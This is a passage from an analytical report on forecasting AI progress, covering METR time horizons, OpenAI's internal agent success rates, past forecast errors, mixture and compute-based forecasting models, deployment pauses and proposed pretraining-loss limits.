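| Tasks passed | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 20 hours | 113 hours | 312 hours | no upper limit |

Increasing the number of successes from eight to nine nearly triples the estimate. METR's real fits are steadier because they also use shorter tasks, but a single task can still change them substantially. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

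Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and experienced programmers might have to leave their jobs to do it. Estimating completion times is cheaper but adds another source of error for the longest tasks, where data are already scarce.

### Success rates inside the laboratories

Companies can also record how often agents succeed at the work their own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported such success rates for January to July. OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need, used an AI agent to classify the outcomes, and left out uncertain ones. Success rates generally rose, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

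A second post titled *Research acceleration*, published by OpenAI on 18 November 2026, reports how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Agents' success rates ranged widely depending on the task, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. An average across these tasks can rise because the mix of tasks changes, even if the agents don't improve. For example, if monitoring went from 20% to 40% of the tasks, and the rest were writing code for those systems, the average would rise from 36% to 47%.

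OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November figures. This change could make the published rates overstate or understate the improvement. They would understate it if researchers now delegate vaguer and harder tasks of the same length.

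Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI is taking over some parts of the work.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converts the two companies' data into time horizons, the length of tasks on which agents succeed 80% of the time. He estimates horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons he derives from the ECI are about 9 hours and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

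Part of that difference comes from extrapolation. Naam converts ECI scores into horizons using the rule that every five-point increase doubles the 80% horizon, and he applies it to models beyond the range that METR has measured well. On the METR chart he uses, Claude Mythos Preview has the longest 80% horizon, at about 4 hours. That is 15 times as long as 16 minutes. This comparison is also imperfect, because Mythos Preview is an older model from a different company.

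Familiarity with the code could explain much of the remaining gap. METR bases task lengths on skilled people who are new to the code, and Naam notes that someone who knows it might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the code, a 16-minute task there could take one of METR's testers up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. A tenfold adjustment would shrink OpenAI's gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold, and Google's from 41-fold to about 4-fold. But ten is the upper end of Naam's range, and OpenAI describes its measure only as the estimated time a human would take, without specifying how well that person knows the code.

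Researchers also give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the agents' tools sometimes fail. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to 16 minutes to allow for both. It is hard to know whether he raised it enough, because an 80% standard is extremely sensitive to such failures.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 21 minutes, and 15% of requests then start failing for reasons unrelated to their length. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the model must now succeed on 94% of the rest, which it does only when they are very short. Its 80% horizon falls to less than 4 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to 77 minutes. If more than 20% of requests failed this way, it would have no 80% horizon.

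An agent with a short 80% horizon can still be useful. OpenAI's researchers said they would trade a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. They can check an agent's work, correct it and run several agents at once, so even an agent that often fails can save them a lot of time.

### Is the gap growing?

If agents' horizons on real work were always a tenth of their horizons on benchmarks, both would grow at the same rate, and a forecaster could divide the projected benchmark horizon by ten. This would be wrong if horizons on real work grew more slowly. For example, if they doubled every eight months and benchmark horizons doubled every four, the ratio between the two would double every eight months.

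Early evidence favoured a constant gap between AI performance on messier and less messy tasks. Todd points out that METR rated its original tasks for messiness, and found that AI did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar rate. But none of those tasks was as messy as original research. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that METR listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, including automatic scoring. Developers have since concentrated RL on tasks that software can score, so the similar rates of improvement might not have lasted.

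Naam thinks the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend, if extended, would predict. OpenAI's published success rates for March and October allow a rough check. The horizons in the table come from fitting a METR-style curve to each month's two success rates, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

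| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

According to the Russian report, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. If the horizon derived from benchmarks doubles with every five points, it would double about every 3.7 months. Over these seven months, the gap therefore grew by a factor of about 1.4 at the 50% level and 2.9 at the 80% level.

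The 80% figure is much weaker evidence. It matches Naam's 16 minutes without any of his adjustments, but it depends on extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, and at 38% it would be 7 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.0 and 2.3 hours in both cases. OpenAI has charted more than these two ranges of task length, so Naam's estimate may be steadier, but his comparison still covers only four months at one company.

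The evidence points to a large and probably growing gap, though it is growing slowly at the 50% level. Forecasters can still use benchmark growth rates at that level if they lower them modestly. If the March-to-October rates continued for two years, an uncorrected forecast would be about 3.4 times too high, or roughly nine months early. At the 80% level, benchmark growth rates are not yet a sound basis for forecasts. The 80% horizon depends heavily on how well models handle vague requests and faulty tools. Benchmarks mostly leave these out, so progress on them needn't follow progress on benchmarks.

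## How can forecasts allow for changes in practice?

Forecasters can't know what developers will change next, but they can spread their probability over several growth rates instead of relying on a single trend line. They can also forecast the causes of progress and estimate capabilities from those. Past forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated progress, and changes in training explain only some of the errors.

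### How well extrapolation has worked

In 2024 David Owen tested whether training compute predicts scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), he could predict average performance across many tasks but not performance on individual tasks.

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting the best available score. Two predicted the score directly from training compute or release date. The other four used a straight line to predict a general measure of capability, then an S-curve to convert that measure into a score. The general measure was either a model's Chatbot Arena rating or a combined benchmark score like the one Ruan and colleagues used. They fitted each method to older models and tested it on newer ones, using 38 models in all. The table gives the typical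 error in percentage points.

| Route to the score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the combined benchmark measure | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The date worked best, probably because it reflects both larger budgets and better training recipes. Some test periods lasted only two months, though, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate a forecast a year ahead would be.

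Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores for January 2026. A separate survey asked 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results.

| Benchmark | Pimpale's forecast | Survey median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
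| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | – | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast error on RE-Bench is the one most likely to have come from a change in training. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves almost entirely to models that predated reasoning models, and they warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low. The survey's respondents already knew about reasoning models, and their median forecast was nearly exact. The comparison is imperfect because Pimpale and colleagues' RE-Bench data came from lightly tuned agents, and the actual score covers only five of the seven tasks.

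This explanation fits the other benchmarks less well. Both forecasts were too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified, so knowing about reasoning models made little difference there. The survey's errors were proportionally larger outside benchmarks. Respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

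### Scenarios and expert panels

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted.

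The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Taking each of the 15 predictions separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, partly because seven of them concerned compute. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, but by then it had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the miss on SWE-bench. Some of the apparent catching up may come from dropping those predictions.

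Expert panels have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss was large, but a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five.

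In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

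The experts' forecast implied a doubling time of about 216 days, longer than any of METR's estimates. A change in release practice also made the question harder to answer. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, so anyone who expected METR to measure only publicly released models would have left that model out of their forecast.

Todd, by contrast, had overestimated Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon. He used Anthropic's own capability index to estimate it at about 6 hours, roughly twice METR's figure.

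A forecast can fail without any break in a trend if it assumes the wrong rate of progress. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on an older forecast, Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines. Cotra forecast spending and hardware prices well, but she assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the assumed rate and 243-fold at the actual rate. Her estimate came mainly from AlexNet, an old image-recognition task on which researchers had already made most of the easy improvements.

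The evidence that forecast errors cluster around changes in practice is only suggestive, because few published forecasts cover the arrival of reasoning models and most of the graded ones were made afterwards.

### The choice of growth rate

The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and extends it at each of METR's three doubling times.

| Doubling time | Models included | February 2027 | February 2029 |
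|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2024 onwards | 206 hours | 61,000 hours |
| 131 days | 2023 onwards | 83 hours | 3,900 hours |
| 196 days | 2019 onwards | 44 hours | 580 hours |

The fastest forecast is almost five times the slowest after one year and about 105 times the slowest after three. Assuming a working year of about 2,000 hours, the forecasts for 2029 range from three and a half months to 30 years of work.

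It is hard to tell quickly which rate is right, because all three forecasts pass 16 hours within 12 weeks, and METR's tasks at the time could not reliably measure anything longer.

### A mixture forecast

A forecaster can give each rate a probability instead of choosing one, for example 35% for the fast rate, 45% for the middle one and 20% for the slow one. These weights are a judgement, but Epoch AI found that several different curves predicted recent data almost equally well, which is a good reason not to put all the weight on one.

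The forecaster should also allow for a new break in the trend. Since 2019 the pace has clearly changed once, in 2024, and possibly again in late 2025. One or two breaks in seven years suggest a 14% to 29% chance of a break each year. This calculation uses 20% and assumes, for simplicity, that any break comes halfway through the year and is equally likely to double or halve the pace.

| Starting rate | No break (80%) | Pace doubles (10%) | Pace halves (10%) |
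|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (35%) | 206 hours | 853 hours | 101 hours |
| 131 days (45%) | 83 hours | 217 hours | 51 hours |
| 196 days (20%) | 44 hours | 83 hours | 32 hours |

Each cell's probability is its row percentage multiplied by its column percentage. The top middle cell, for example, has a probability of 35% × 10%, or 3.5%.

The median forecast for February 2027 is 83 hours, whether or not it allows for a break. The chance of passing 200 hours rises only from 35% to 36%, but the average rises from 118 to 142 hours because allowing for a break adds a small chance of very fast growth. Breaks matter more in longer forecasts, since the chance of at least one over three years is 49%.

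A forecaster can raise or lower the 20% in response to evidence about causes. Pachocki gives one reason to raise it in his post for OpenAI. He thinks AI could produce an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027, as it recently did with results in mathematics. He also says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's newest models, though he credits automation with only a small part of the 2026 acceleration.

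New results should shift the weights too, but usually by less than people expect. Suppose that six months after Opus 4.6, METR estimates a new model's horizon at 50 hours. The forecast for that date is 50 hours at the fast rate, 32 at the middle rate and 23 at the slow rate. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard error of about one doubling. If the new estimate is equally uncertain, the updated weights are 43% for the fast rate, 44% for the middle and 13% for the slow, so a result exactly on the fast trend raises that trend's probability by only eight points.

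Forecasters can learn more from several different indicators than from one noisy measurement. In spring 2026 Todd named the results that would show whether progress was accelerating, including the ECI scores of the next releases, Anthropic's revenue growth and the price of renting chips. Naming them in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

### Putting new training methods into units of compute

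A mixture forecast allows for breaks without explaining them. Another approach is to estimate how much a new method adds. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain to measure this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*.

The gain from a new method is C′/C, where C is the training compute of a model that uses the method and C′ is the estimated training compute that an otherwise similar model would need to reach the same score without it. If a model that can use a calculator matches a plain model trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

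Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model using a given method beat a larger model without it, so most of their figures are lower limits.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use tools such as search and a calculator | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
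| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on human instructions and preferences | Over 3,900 for following instructions, none on many other tasks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

A forecaster can use the gain to estimate how large a level shift to expect. Ho and colleagues estimate that five times the compute is equivalent to about six months of progress, and 20 times to about 11 months. But adding such a gain to a general index would be misleading, because the same method can greatly improve results on one benchmark and leave them unchanged on another, as the last row of the table shows.

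Davidson and colleagues also caution that they don't know how gains combine or how the gains change with model size. For example, step-by-step prompting tends to help larger models more. They predicted, nine months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, that cheap methods of this kind would continue to improve AI. But no one could have used their figures to predict how much reinforcement learning would add to step-by-step reasoning.

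### What happens if compute growth slows?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two assumptions. The first is that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A. The second is that algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

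Here λ measures how much experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of the total compute, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

where γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. If compute went from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, a seven-month doubling time for the horizon would become 14 months.

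The formula holds only if γ stays constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share a recipe. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the horizon, or 95% after they corrected for inefficient splits between model size and data. The largest models fell a little below the line. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

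In a forecast based on OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. A 50% horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer for the 80% horizon because it starts further behind, so more of its growth happens after the slowdown.

The model assumes that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. It therefore rules out a future in which AI researchers speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. It also assumes a constant ratio between horizon growth and compute growth, but METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up after October 2025 without faster growth in training compute. Experimental compute might have grown faster, which would be consistent with the model. If it didn't, the ratio changed, and a forecast based on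 the old ratio would underestimate horizon growth.

### Models of automated research

The AI Futures Project's model includes the effect that Whitfill and colleagues leave out. It tracks compute, human labour and AI assistance, and estimates when AI will become what the group calls an automated coder, meaning that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

The model has 33 parameters. Kwa built a version with eight, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The share of research tasks that AI can do, f, follows an S-curve:

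f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E₅₀))

C is compute, S is the efficiency of software, and E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. v sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves. AI does a fraction f of the tasks and people do the rest, so their work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, or ten times as fast when f is 90%. Faster research raises S, which raises f again.

Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032, but he describes his parameter values as educated guesses. He thinks a test on past data is probably impossible because AI automated hardly any research before 2025. In the larger model, he found that changing a single parameter could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, which the data can't yet show.

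The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts a lot. Three months after the group published its forecasting model, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August 2026 the group added two other ways to set the date, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the current uplift is only 1.5, growth takes only one more doubling, for a total of 26 months. If the doubling time is instead about 3.5 months, as the group calculates from surveys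 of Anthropic's staff, the total falls to 15 months.

The time-horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave similar dates, which the group finds somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

### Missing inputs

Causal models need data that leading developers no longer publish. Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on release dates rather than training compute, partly because compute was unknown for most leading models. Whitfill and colleagues had to reconstruct OpenAI's compute from tax filings and Epoch's estimates, guessing which chips the company used, how heavily it used them and what it paid. The AI Futures Project believes that by early 2026 no company had done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's, but says secrecy makes a larger one hard to rule out.

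Replacing the date with a guess about compute doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. In Pimpale's tests, the date was usually the better predictor, even when compute estimates were available. But a forecaster can't use the date alone to estimate what would happen if companies bought fewer chips. Causal models are most useful for such conditional questions, where a rough answer is better than none. For forecasting the next six months with no known change in inputs, the trend line is probably the better choice.

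### Deliberate slowdowns

Developers can also choose to slow down. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in deployment-focused RL training of its latest models. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, according to its post "Path to Astra". On 31 August Anthropic said in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" that it had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models for 11 days from 20 September.

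Pauses this short barely show in a trend. Even if OpenAI's progress had stopped for 25 days, it would have lost about one ECI point at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Its time horizon would have been about 12% shorter, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimates. A six-month halt across the industry would reduce progress by 7 ECI points, enough to show up clearly.

The AI Futures Project now says its forecasts are conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible". Before August 2026 it hadn't been clear about this, and some of its forecasters had assumed it while others hadn't thought much about it. To turn such a forecast into an unconditional one, a reader can use

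P(by date t) = (1 − q) × F(t) + q × F(t − d)

Suppose a forecast that assumes no slowdown gives a milestone a 30% chance of being reached by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2028. A slowdown that delayed progress by one year would reduce the 2028 chance to 30%. If the probability of that slowdown is 40%, the overall chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2028 is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30%, or 42%.

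Conditional forecasts are harder to grade. If the automated coder doesn't arrive on time, a forecaster can blame the pauses of 2026, however short they were. Forecasters could prevent this by stating in advance which events count as a slowdown and how much delay each would excuse.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

Pachocki proposes that leading developers agree not to exceed a certain level of capability until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. They would define the first limit by pretraining loss and other measurements, and name a concrete achievement that would lift it, such as a successor to current monitoring of models' written reasoning. Further limits would follow. He expects major new abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, so the first limit might be just above that range.

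If developers kept to such a limit, loss would level off, but capability might keep rising because developers would have a strong reason to invest in RL and longer reasoning instead. The limit would then change the relation between loss and capability that had justified it, much as Lucas warned about economic policy.

The compute-equivalent gain can be used to estimate the size of this problem. Suppose a model stops at a loss of 0.70 and then gets a method worth five times its training compute. If the exponent is 0.178, as in the corrected Chinchilla fit, then on tasks where the method helps, the model would perform like one with a loss of about 0.675 if the floor is 0.6, or 0.60 if the floor is 0.3. Both losses are past Pachocki's range. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer for this reason, with precautions that begin before a model reaches the dangerous level.

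A limit would also change how developers treat the measurement. Today they want a low loss, so the main worry is that test text has leaked into the training data. Under a limit, a developer that wanted to continue would benefit from a higher reported loss. It could leave out training data that resembles the test text, which would raise the measured loss without weakening the model much elsewhere. It could also move some text prediction into a later stage of training, after the official measurement. Pachocki himself says new methods can blur the line between stages.

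An outside body could make this harder by choosing the test text, keeping it secret, covering several subjects and measuring the model again after post-training. These steps would not address gains from RL, so the agreement would also need limits on measured abilities, which a model could exceed even if its loss were acceptable.
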